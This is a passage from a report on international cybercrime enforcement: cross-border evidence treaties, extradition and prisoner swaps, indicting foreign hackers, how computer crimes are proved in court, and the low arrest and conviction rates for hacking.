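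2. A British prosecutor writes a formal letter that sets out the facts, the suspected offence, the data wanted and the reason for wanting it.
3. The Home Office checks the letter and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
4. Lawyers there check that the treaty covers the request. To get the contents of emails, they also need probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. If the letter is too thin, they send it back for more facts.
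5. An American prosecutor takes the request to a judge, who issues a warrant.
6. The company hands over the data, American officials review it, and the file returns to Manchester through the same offices.

The United States took ten months on average to answer valid requests for electronic records, according to a 2013 review for President Obama that Perloff-Giles cites. A 2014 assessment by the committee that oversees the main cybercrime treaty found that responses normally took six to 24 months, and that investigators abandoned many requests. Both figures are more than a decade old, so the typical wait may have changed.

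Preservation orders protect data only if it still exists and the police know where it is, so they help less against an attack through relays. Suppose the trail from the hospital runs through servers in two countries, and both hosting companies delete their logs after six months. If police preserve the first server's logs at once but wait ten months to read them, the second server's logs will have been gone for four months by the time police learn where to look.

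Requests can also fail because assistance treaties typically require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries, or because the country that receives the request lacks the expertise to carry it out. In other cases, no request is ever sent. The FBI's Thomas Kubic told Congress in 2001 that the losses in any one place may be too small for prosecutors to take the case, even if the scheme's total losses are very large.

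International cooperation can work when the stakes are high enough. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (Peters and Jordan, 2019) describes the hunt for a ring that attacked more than 100 financial institutions in over 40 countries and caused losses of more than €1 billion. Spanish police arrested the suspected leader in 2018 with help from the FBI, Romania, Moldova, Belarus, Taiwan and several security companies. The investigation took years, and Peters and Jordan consider cooperation on this scale rare.

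### Faster routes to the data

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. An American warrant now covers any data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the company keeps it. The act also allows agreements for two countries to accept each other's orders. Under the British agreement, detectives in Manchester could get an order from a British judge, and the Home Office could send it to the email company without involving an American prosecutor or court. British orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

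The European Union has a similar system among its members. A prosecutor in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days. This has been possible since 18 August 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Σε ισχύ ο κανονισμός ΕΕ για ηλεκτρονικά αποδεικτικά στοιχεία σε ποινικές έρευνες* (2026).

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, mostly works through governments. Its parties must outlaw the main computer crimes, which makes dual criminality easier to satisfy. They must also be able to preserve data quickly for one another and run a 24-hour contact point. A later addition, the *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, would let police ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's details. It would also let countries set up joint investigations and help each other immediately in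 emergencies. Requests for the contents of an account would normally still go through governments.

The newest treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, covers extradition and the sharing of electronic evidence. The treaty figures below come from the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and, for the UN convention, from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

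| Route | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| CLOUD Act | Law since 2018; agreements with Britain and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024 |
| EU electronic evidence regulation | Applies since 18 August |
| Budapest Convention | In force since 2004; 82 parties |
| Second Additional Protocol | Not in force; 52 countries have signed and 4 of them have ratified, one short of the 5 it needs |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not in force; 96 countries have signed and 3 have ratified, out of the 40 it needs |

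Britain and the United States have signed the Second Protocol but not ratified it. The United States has not signed the UN convention, which makes the convention less useful to investigators, because American companies hold so much of the world's email.

Most of these routes connect countries that were already willing to help each other. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have not joined the Budapest Convention. All four signed the UN convention on the day it opened for signature, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

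### The UN convention and its critics

Russia proposed the UN convention. It had helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Russia wanted a global treaty that also covered extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. The General Assembly adopted a narrower text in December 2024, which deals mainly with crimes such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse.

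Critics are more worried about the rules on evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco opposed the treaty. They argued that it requires countries to set up "broad electronic surveillance" without adequately protecting basic rights, as TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects* reports. The evidence rules apply to all serious crimes, which the treaty defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if they have nothing to do with hacking. A government that imprisons people for five years for insulting the president could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. The fear has some basis, since Peters and Jordan report that political leaders have regularly used measures against cybercrime to target journalists, dissidents and opposition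 figures.

The treaty's defenders point out that a state can refuse a request if it suspects political persecution. Meduza adds that countries need only be able to act on individual requests, not to record everyone's traffic, and that the Budapest Convention also requires powers to intercept traffic in real time. *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime* (Mishra, 2025) quotes a speech in which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, stressed the benefit to poorer countries and promised that none "will be left defenceless". The Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, thinks the high number of signatures reflects real opportunities that many of these countries see in the treaty.

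The right to refuse can protect a dissident whose email is in Norway, but not one whose email is in a country that also jails dissidents. Two such governments could already help each other without a treaty, so the extra harm depends on how much easier the convention makes this cooperation.

Outside groups could report such abuses, but governments disagree about how much to let them participate, and negotiators failed to agree on the rules in January 2026. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) warn in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that some proposals would restrict what these groups may say about particular countries. Another UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp sees this as a new opportunity for Russia to try to control information.

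After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the Global Initiative expected the 40 ratifications to come fairly quickly. More than a year later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified, all with reservations. Azerbaijan's reservation, as quoted in Verdragenbank, makes unauthorised access a crime only if the intruder defeats security measures to obtain data or has some other dishonest purpose. Accessing an unprotected system out of curiosity could therefore be a crime in the UK but not in Azerbaijan, so dual criminality could still block a request between two parties to the same treaty.

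Russia's government plans to submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, but ratification would not oblige Russia to hand over its own citizens. A country that refuses to extradite someone because of nationality must refer the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. Few people would expect those prosecutors to vigorously pursue a suspect who works for their own country's intelligence service.

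### From a warrant to an arrest

In May 2000 a virus spread around the world in emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", stealing passwords, destroying files and causing an estimated $10 billion of damage. Internet providers traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines. But as Perloff-Giles recounts, Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case because hacking was not a crime there. The United States also charged him but could not extradite him, for the same reason. The Philippines outlawed computer crime within six weeks, but the new law did not cover what de Guzman had already done.

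The Philippines has since joined the Budapest Convention, and a student could no longer avoid prosecution for the same conduct in the same way. The gap reopens whenever only a few countries create a new offence, which could easily happen with an AI development offence.

Making the same act a crime in both countries doesn't help if the suspect's government refuses to extradite him. In 2014 the United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, over malware that had caused more than $100 million in losses, and later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. But such protection can depend on politics. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies. Cooperation collapsed a few weeks later when Russia invaded Ukraine.

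Friendly countries also sometimes refuse to extradite suspects. Gary McKinnon, a Londoner, admitted entering American military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002, and said he was looking for evidence of UFOs. British courts approved his extradition, but in October 2012 Theresa May, then home secretary, blocked it because he had Asperger's syndrome and depression and was at high risk of suicide. British prosecutors decided not to try him in Britain either, since most of the witnesses and evidence were in America.

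Parliament then gave judges more power to keep such cases in Britain. In February 2018 the High Court used that power to stop the extradition of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of breaking into the computers of several US agencies. The judges held that he could be tried in England and that his mental and physical health would make extradition oppressive. They urged British prosecutors to pursue the case so that, if guilty, he would not go unpunished.

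Suspects whose governments protect them often lose that protection when they go on holiday abroad. In June 2025 French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport on an American warrant. American authorities accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that had attacked about 900 organisations. His lawyer said that he was useless with computers and had bought a second-hand one. Suspects can be arrested even in a country without an extradition treaty. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) describes how a rich and well-connected Russian hacker was arrested on a family holiday in the Maldives, with help from a customs agreement between the Maldives and the United States.

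### Prisoner exchanges

That hacker, Roman Seleznev, had stolen payment-card data on a huge scale, and in 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He returned to Russia in August 2024 in the prisoner swap that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. The same swap freed Vladislav Klyushin, another Russian, whose group had stolen companies' financial results before publication and traded on them. Swiss police had arrested Klyushin on a skiing trip in 2021, and he was serving nine years. In February 2025 Russia released Marc Fogel, an American teacher, in return for Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money through a cryptocurrency exchange.

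Seleznev and Klyushin each served a little over a third of their sentences. If potential hackers discount the future like the Italian prisoners described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.74, such early releases weaken deterrence less than they seem to. To someone with that discount factor, the first ten years of Seleznev's 27-year sentence account for 95% of its perceived severity, and the 40 months Klyushin served account for about 68% of the perceived severity of his nine-year sentence. Early release would weaken deterrence more for more patient offenders.

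A prisoner exchange weakens enforcement more when it happens before trial. France released Kasatkin in January 2026 in return for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom Russia had imprisoned. Kasatkin had spent under seven months in custody, and no court had decided whether he was guilty. Exchanges may also encourage Russia to arrest foreigners it can trade, so enforcing the law against hackers could put other countries' citizens at risk.

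### Charging people who stay abroad

American prosecutors often charge hackers they do not expect to arrest. The indictment of five Chinese army officers in 2014 was the first for hacking by agents of a foreign state, and an FBI investigator later put the chance of catching them at "about zero". Eoyang and Keitner, in *Cybercrime vs. Cyberwar*, call the practice "attribution by indictment", and Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer examined it in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). Prosecutors do this partly to show the public which state was behind an attack. An indictment that details names, dates and email accounts is more persuasive than a minister's hint, even if the case never goes to trial.

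Prosecutors also hope to identify, deter and punish attackers, including those who work for governments. But Eoyang and Keitner acknowledge that the need for foreign cooperation has been a major obstacle to deterrence, even when investigators know who carried out an attack and have evidence they could use in court.

Occasionally police can arrest one of the defendants. In 2017 the United States charged two FSB officers and two hackers over the theft of data from Yahoo. Police arrested only Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, and an American judge sentenced him to five years. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport on American charges that he stole research on Covid-19 under the direction of China's Ministry of State Security. His lawyer said prosecutors had the wrong man, and his co-defendant was still at large.

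An indictment therefore does some harm to a person who stays at home. It makes travel dangerous, and it attaches the word "criminal" to a real name and sometimes a photograph. In a doctoral dissertation, Nguyen argues that this informal punishment can deter people without an arrest. The dissertation studies "bare" indictments, which charge people in countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States, and divides attackers by motive. Indictments tended to deter those who wanted status, because a public accusation takes away the prestige they sought, and thrill seekers, for whom the excitement was no longer worth the trouble. They tended not to deter people who attacked for money.

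The theory is plausible, and it fits what happened after the first charges against Park Jin Hyok in 2018. Nguyen found that the Lazarus group was not deterred and kept stealing for North Korea. A government that needs foreign currency can spend stolen money even if its reputation suffers.

The evidence that indictments caused the other changes is much weaker, and Nguyen concedes that nobody has rigorously proved causality. China is the main example of deterred status seekers. Known Chinese intrusions into foreign companies fell steeply between 2013 and 2016, and Nguyen places the start of the fall around the 2014 indictment. But Mandiant had exposed the same army unit in 2013, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and China was reorganising its armed forces. The attackers may also have become harder to detect, which would have reduced known intrusions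 even if the real number had not changed.

The finding about thrill seekers depends heavily on how one classifies a single case. Two Iranians ran SamSam, a program that locked the computers of hospitals and cities, including Atlanta's, and demanded payment. Their attacks stopped immediately after the United States indicted them in November 2018. Nguyen infers from their behaviour that they were mainly after the thrill, but they had collected about $6 million in ransoms, and many people would classify them as profit seekers. SamSam would then be an example of an indictment deterring profit seekers. On the day of the indictment, the US Treasury also published the bitcoin addresses through which the ransoms had passed, so the two men may have stopped because cashing out had become harder.

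Another limitation is that Nguyen selected cases in which prosecutors had brought charges, so the dissertation can't show how often similar groups stop without an indictment. Hackers often retire, change names or move to other work. Nguyen does include cases where deterrence failed, among them Russian disinformation campaigns and an international coalition's effort against APT40, a Chinese group.

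*Cyber legalism* (Kello, 2021) also uses Russia as its main counterexample. After four years of indictments and financial sanctions, Russian state hackers were suspected of entering thousands of computers in more than a dozen US federal departments and agencies in the SolarWinds campaign. Kello concludes that the attackers were "harassed but largely undeterred" and wants punishments that damage the material interests of the states behind them. The continued attacks show that indictments did not stop Russia, but there might have been more attacks without them. A better test would compare similar hacking groups over the same period to see whether more of them stopped when prosecutors had named their members than when they had not.

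## Proving a computer crime in court

Prosecutors can indict a hacker who stays in Moscow without ever having to prove the charges. At trial, they usually have to prove four things beyond reasonable doubt: someone accessed a computer, the access was unauthorised, the defendant was responsible, and the defendant had the state of mind the offence requires. Some offences require more. For taking national security information, the US Department of Justice's older manual, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, also lists possible injury to the United States or benefit to a foreign nation, and the wilful sharing or keeping of the information. Reasonable doubt about any one element is enough for an acquittal.

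### Access

Access is usually the easiest element to prove. Under section 1 of the British act, even a failed login can be an offence if the person intended to gain unauthorised access. In a denial-of-service case, the prosecutor proves interference instead of access.

Proof of a computer crime comes mainly from the victim's own records of what connected to the machine, when, and which files it opened. Many victims don't have such records. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* attributes this partly to a shortage of security staff, and quotes an executive at AvePoint who says many organisations aren't prepared to preserve the evidence a prosecution needs. AvePoint sells data protection, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. For example, a hospital that wipes its infected servers to reopen its wards quickly may also erase the record of how the attacker got in.

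### Authorisation

Whether access was authorised is harder to decide when someone misused a computer they had a right to use than when an intruder stole a password. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. His login was valid, but his department let him use it only for police work. Federal prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a jury convicted him.

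The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The legal publication Lawfare describes the court's view of the statute as "all about gates", meaning that a person breaks this law only by entering a computer, or part of one, that is closed to them. The database was open to Van Buren, so his reason for searching it did not matter. Under the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy could have committed a crime.

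The court did not decide whether a clause in a contract counts as a gate, as a password clearly does. Federal prosecutors mostly follow the narrower answer. Under the US Department of Justice's charging policy, also titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* and updated in May 2022, they charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or settings divide the computer into areas and the defendant entered a forbidden one. That covers opening another customer's account on a shared web service, but not embellishing a dating profile against the site's rules. The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. But it is internal guidance that gives defendants no enforceable rights, and a later administration could withdraw it.

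These limits exclude some harmful conduct from the hacking law, although a police officer who sells information may still be guilty of another crime. They also make the remaining cases easier to prove, because whether a password protected a folder is a technical fact and less open to argument than whether a search served a proper business purpose.

### The person at the keyboard

Identity is much harder to prove, since an IP address identifies only an internet connection. *Technical Soddi Defenses* (Steel, 2014) describes several American cases in which police searched the wrong home because a neighbour had been using the household's Wi-Fi. In Evansville, a SWAT team raided a woman's house over online threats against the police, and officers later arrested her neighbour for posting them. In another case, a man named Ardolf cracked the security on his neighbours' network, then used their connection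 to download child abuse images and to send threats to Vice President Joe Biden in their name.

Even when police find the right computer, its owner may claim that someone else was using it. Lawyers call this the SODDI defence, for "some other dude did it". The version that blames malware is called the Trojan horse defence, after programs that look harmless but can let an outsider take control of a computer.

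The Trojan defence's most famous success was the acquittal of Aaron Caffrey, a 19-year-old from Dorset, in Britain's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act. In September 2001 an attack had badly slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. Both sides agreed that it came from Caffrey's home computer, and he admitted belonging to a group called Allied Haxor Elite, according to Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury*. Prosecutors said he had been aiming at another chat room user and hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said other hackers had used a Trojan to take over his computer, launched the attack and planted the evidence.

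Examiners found attack tools on Caffrey's computer but no trace of a Trojan. The defence argued that the Trojan could have erased itself, while prosecution experts testified that no such technology existed. In October 2003 the jury unanimously acquitted Caffrey after three hours. Neil Barrett, a prosecution expert, told The Register that the verdict "opens the floodgates" to similar arguments (*Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions*, 2003).

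In the United States, at least, the Trojan horse defence, in which a defendant blames malware for the crime, doesn't seem to have led to acquittals since 2004. That year, Brenner and colleagues suggested in *Trojan Horse Defense* that it might work only while the public knew little about computers. Ten years later, Steel searched published American cases since 2004 and found none in which blaming malware or another person had led to an acquittal. A British review, *The first 10 years of the Trojan Horse defence* (Bowles and Hernandez-Castro, 2015), listed cases from 2003 to 2012 in which defendants had used the defence with varying success.

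Neither study gives a success rate for the defence. Many acquittals produce no published opinion, and prosecutors may drop a case before trial if the defence looks strong. Massachusetts prosecutors dropped their case against Michael Fiola, a state employee, after an examiner found malware on his work laptop. Nearly all of Steel's criminal cases also concerned child abuse images. The defence ought to be more plausible in hacking cases, because hackers do route attacks through other people's computers, but Steel found that defendants rarely tried it in those cases.

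Steel thinks many defence experts reasoned badly. They found malware on a computer, noted that malware could in theory download illegal images, and concluded that it had. A sound analysis would run the malware or study its code to see whether it could have done what the prosecution described. If the program gave an outsider remote control, the analysis would also have to show that it was active at the time of the alleged offence. This is a sensible standard for an expert, but the law doesn't require defendants to prove their innocence, and Caffrey's jury acquitted him on much weaker evidence.

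*R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) shows how investigators can answer the defence. Police had found child abuse images on an English defendant's iPhone and Android phone, and he said someone had hacked him. Ali, an expert witness in the case, checked whether anyone had disabled the phones' security restrictions, searched for traces of known spyware, and worked out how the images had arrived. The only warning signs came from web pages the defendant had visited while researching cybersecurity. Breaking into two up-to-date phones with different operating systems would also have required secret software flaws that sell for millions of dollars. The defendant dropped the hacking claim when he testified, and instead blamed friends who had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The jury convicted him.

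Caffrey's prosecutors could offer little more than the absence of a Trojan, whereas Ali could explain where the images came from. A jury can be sure of that kind of explanation even if nobody can rule out every imaginable intruder. But Ali's argument from price will weaken as AI models make secret flaws cheaper to find.

### What the defendant knew

American prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, though not that the defendant had read the statute. Suppose an employee resigns and her login still works a month later. She knows the relevant facts if she uses it after reading an email that told her to stay out, but not if the company decided to bar her and never told her.

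The Justice Department's policy lists several ways to prove this knowledge. The defendant may have received a clear warning, or have said or done something that showed awareness of breaking in. A technical barrier can also be evidence, even if it failed to keep the defendant out. For example, an hour spent guessing passwords is strong evidence both that access was restricted and that the defendant knew it.

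Knowledge is harder to prove if software acted without a specific instruction. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), which Steel discusses, the defendant's computer had about 19,000 child abuse images in the folder where a browser automatically stores copies of web pages. The appeals court held that prosecutors could not charge him with possessing those copies if he did not know about them and could not control them.

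The jury in *R v F* faced a similar problem. The defendant had asked to join a group on the messaging app Telegram, and the app had downloaded most of the images automatically. Ali thought he had copied only some of them intentionally. The jurors asked how sure they had to be about his intention, and the judge told them they must be sure he had meant to download at least one image in each category. They found him guilty on every count in less than an hour. An AI agent can do far more without a specific instruction than a messaging app can, so its operator's intent may be even harder to prove.

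### Evidence from a secret method

Sometimes the government has good evidence but doesn't want to explain how it got that evidence. In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a site for sharing child abuse images that users reached through Tor, and kept it running for about two weeks. Agents used the site to send visitors' computers a program that bypassed the Tor browser's protections and reported their real IP addresses. One address led to Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington state.

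In *United States v. Michaud*, the defence asked for the program's full code. Prosecutors offered the part that collected the address but refused to reveal the exploit, the part that broke into the computer. Michaud's lawyers argued that they needed the exploit to check whether the program had done more than the warrant allowed, and whether it had left his computer open to someone else who could have planted the images. Because the FBI itself had put malware on the computer, the defence could make a version of Caffrey's argument.

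The judge accepted that the government had a good reason for secrecy and that Michaud had a good reason to see the code. In May 2016 he let the government keep the exploit secret but excluded the evidence that depended on it. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2017, telling the court that they had to choose between disclosing classified information and dismissing the indictment.

Most other judges in the Playpen cases refused such requests from the defence, and by May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States, so the government could accept losing the Michaud case. The choice is harder if the evidence against a hacker comes from an informant inside a foreign ministry, because one trial could expose the informant and cut off information about other attacks.

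With some exceptions, British law bans the use of communications intercepted by British agencies as evidence in criminal trials. If an agency intercepts a call in which a suspect orders an attack, detectives can use the recording to guide their investigation, but the jury will normally never hear it.

### Whether the records are right

Courts also have to decide whether to trust a computer's records. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the defence needs only a little evidence to displace the presumption, at least in principle. The prosecution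 must then prove to the criminal standard that the records are reliable.

The Post Office scandal showed how badly this can work. Branches kept their accounts on a computer system called Horizon, and errors in the software could create shortfalls that did not exist. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran the branches for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. The defendants could say that the totals were wrong, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of the system's faults, and without that evidence the defendants struggled to meet even a low threshold.

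Reform has been slow. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. In September 2026 the government's website still listed this as a closed call for evidence, meaning that no outcome had been published. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a faster remedy in the House of Lords in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendment would have brought back section 69, again requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable.

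The Ministry of Justice worries that a duty to prove that every device works correctly would slow down trials, including rape trials, which often involve digital evidence. One possible compromise is to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. In another submission, the academic project Probable Futures argues that both section 69 and the present rule are out of date, because police and courts increasingly use AI systems whose output is only a probability. Such a system can work exactly as designed and still give the wrong answer in a particular case.

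Hacking trials are harder still, because many of the records come from a machine an intruder controlled. An attacker with full access can delete logs, change the clock or write false entries that incriminate somebody else. The defence could probably displace the presumption just by pointing to the charge, which alleges that someone interfered with the computer. Prosecutors need matching records from places the attacker could not reach, such as the internet provider or a backup that nobody could alter.

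### From "high confidence" to being sure

Intelligence analysts often attribute an attack with "high confidence". In American intelligence reports, this phrase describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgement, and the judgement can still be wrong. Analysts express likelihood separately, with terms such as "very likely" for a probability of 80 to 95%.

Private firms also use the phrase "high confidence". Lin recounts that Mandiant had high confidence that the Chinese hackers it investigated in 2013 belonged to a particular army unit. Mandiant also acknowledged that a secret organisation with similar resources could have spent years running the same kind of espionage campaign just outside the unit's gates. Few readers will find that alternative plausible, but identifying the right unit is not enough to convict any of its members.

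These are roughly the tests for different uses of the same file in Britain:

| Use of the file | What the decision-maker needs | Secret evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence assessment | Good sources and sound reasoning; no fixed probability | Normal |
| Sanctions | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement | Ministers can use it, but may have to defend the decision in court |
| Civil claim | The claim is more likely true than not | The other side must normally see the evidence |
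| Criminal conviction | The jury is sure of every element | The defendant must normally see the evidence |

Suppose investigators think there is a 95% chance that a certain foreign company was responsible for the attack on the Manchester hospital, and an 80% chance that, if it was, a particular programmer carried out the attack. The chance that the programmer did it is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. A minister would have ample grounds to sanction both the company and the programmer, but a jury that put the probability at 76% would have to acquit the programmer.

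Now suppose some of that confidence comes from an intercepted phone call. Without the call, the two probabilities fall to 85% and 65%, and the chance that the programmer did it falls to 55%. The hospital, which has no access to secret intelligence, would have to sue on this weaker evidence and would only just win.

A claimant may also struggle to get ordinary evidence. By 2007 the American recording industry had filed an estimated 30,000 lawsuits over shared music, often with little evidence beyond an IP address. One defendant, Tammie Marson, had an open Wi-Fi network and said that her cheerleading students and her daughter's friends had access to her computer. The record companies dropped the case. Steel found that the defence that someone else did it worked far better in these lawsuits than in criminal trials, even though civil suits have a lower standard of proof, partly because the companies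 could not seize and examine people's computers as the police can.

### Reasons to keep the high standard

If so few hackers end up in prison, one might ask why the law should insist on near certainty. The usual answer is that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and *P* is the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting if

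*k · (1 − P) < P, or P > k / (k + 1)*

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, *k* is 10 and the threshold is about 91%. In a civil dispute over money, wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

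There is some case for a lower threshold when trying the most dangerous hackers, because one who is wrongly acquitted may go on to attack a hundred more hospitals. If a wrongful conviction were only twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold would be 67%. But this argument assumes that *P* is accurate, and computer evidence can make an innocent person look very guilty. Ardolf framed his neighbours using only their Wi-Fi, and whoever attacked the Winter Olympics forged evidence against North Korea.

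Courts convict innocent people even under the present standard. *Wrongful Conviction in England and Wales* (Helm, 2022) examined 88 convictions since 2007 that courts later quashed because of an error of fact, and identified digital evidence, guilty pleas and misleading testimony as the three main contributors. Much of the digital category probably comes from the Horizon cases, in which one faulty system led to wrongful convictions again and again. The figures therefore don't show that digital evidence is generally less reliable than, for example, eyewitness testimony.

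A lower standard might also deter less than its supporters expect. In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, *pf*. If people who commit no crime also face a probability *q* of wrongful conviction, committing the crime adds only *(p − q)f* to their expected punishment. A change that raised *p* and *q* by the same amount would therefore punish more people without deterring any more crime. For most people *q* is close to zero, but it may matter for security researchers, whose honest work can look like an attack.

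A lower standard of proof would let prosecutors bring some cases that they now drop as too weak, but it would not help with earlier steps in enforcement, such as getting crimes reported and taking suspects into custody.

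## How often attackers are caught, and what enforcement has changed

Few governments can say what share of cyber-attacks ends in a conviction, so researchers estimate it from police, court and survey figures that are hard to combine. The best-known estimate comes from Third Way, a Washington think tank. Its 2018 paper *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, compared the arrests American police made for computer crime in 2016 with the complaints victims sent to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

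### Three arrests per thousand complaints

No single agency counted cybercrime arrests in 2016, so Eoyang and colleagues combined several sources. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI's latest figures were 105 arrests in 2014 and 49 in 2015, and Eoyang and colleagues assumed that 2016 was similar. They put the total between 871 and 927. (Their components add up to between 881 and 937, but ten arrests don't change the result.) Victims sent in 298,728 complaints that year, so there were roughly 3 arrests per 1,000 complaints, or 0.3%. If only one victim in six reports the crime, as Eoyang and colleagues assumed, the rate falls to 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000 incidents. American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes that year, which normally means that they arrested and charged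 somebody.

The arrests are mostly for hacking, while the complaints cover almost anything that goes wrong online, including sellers who never deliver. Eoyang and colleagues thought that at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious attempts at a breach, which would put the rate nearer 0.5%. Only 6,849 state and local agencies contributed figures, well under half of those in the country, so the true number of arrests was probably higher. But some arrests lead to no conviction, and the FBI credited leads from its complaints centre with only nine convictions in 2016.

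### What the newer figures add

Victims sent the same centre 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. Only 10,153 complaints, about 1% of the total, were about the five types of crime that the FBI classes as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, malware, hijacked phone numbers and networks of infected computers.

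The arrest rate therefore depends heavily on which complaints are counted. If police had made 900 arrests for hacking in 2025, an invented figure close to the 2016 estimate, the rate would be 0.09% of all complaints but 9% of complaints about cyber threats. The 9% figure is too high, because attacks on computers are also recorded under other headings, such as the 67,456 complaints about breaches of personal data. Companies also leave some attacks unreported. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, reported only $32 million in losses. That sum normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims gave no figure.

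Court records are a firmer source, at least for convictions. The US Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) reports 525 people sentenced in federal courts between fiscal years 2014 and 2021 whose crimes involved hacking. Commission staff identified them by searching case files for signs of hacking and then reading the cases they found. Their definition was broad and included phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords. The annual number ranged from 55 to 81, with no trend, while annual complaints to the FBI rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 791,790 in 2020. Most of the extra complaints were probably about fraud, and sentences come years after the crimes, but there is no sign in these figures that the courts were keeping up.

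Police have become more active against cybercriminals, or at least more public about it. *Tracking the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Selck-Paulsson and Hamila) covers 418 actions against cybercriminals that authorities around the world announced between 2021 and mid-2025. The number rose every year, and the United States led 45% of them. Arrests made up 29%. Orange, the telecoms group whose security company built the dataset, puts takedowns of criminal websites and servers at 17% and criminal charges at 14%. These figures don't give a catch rate, because the dataset includes only actions that authorities chose to announce and doesn't count attacks.

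The two sources also differ on who the offenders are. Russians are the largest national group in Selck-Paulsson and Hamila's data, which include people police have named but not arrested. In the American sentencing data, 71% of those convicted of fraud that involved hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web were US citizens. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference in nationality is what one would expect if prosecutors can name Russians but mostly imprison people closer to home.

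### Britain's numbers

England and Wales have a large household survey that covers both reported and unreported computer misuse, which the United States lacks. According to Turner, a journalist at the technology site Digit, the survey put the number of incidents at about one million in the year to March 2024 and found that victims report only one in 14. In the same year, 199 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). The annual figure has stayed between 179 and 232 since 2020, and was 197 in 2024–25.

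These figures count offences, so a defendant who faces four charges is counted four times. The Crown Prosecution Service could not say how the cases ended. The survey also leaves out attacks on businesses, which the court figures include.

An older comparison is closer to a true catch rate per offence. Peters and Jordan report fewer than 50 convictions under the Act in 2017, against more than 1.2 million estimated offences in the year from April 2017. For 2019, ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* gives 57 prosecutions from 17,600 reported cases.

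| Place and period | Enforcement | Compared with | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2016 | 871–927 arrests | 298,728 complaints | 0.3% |
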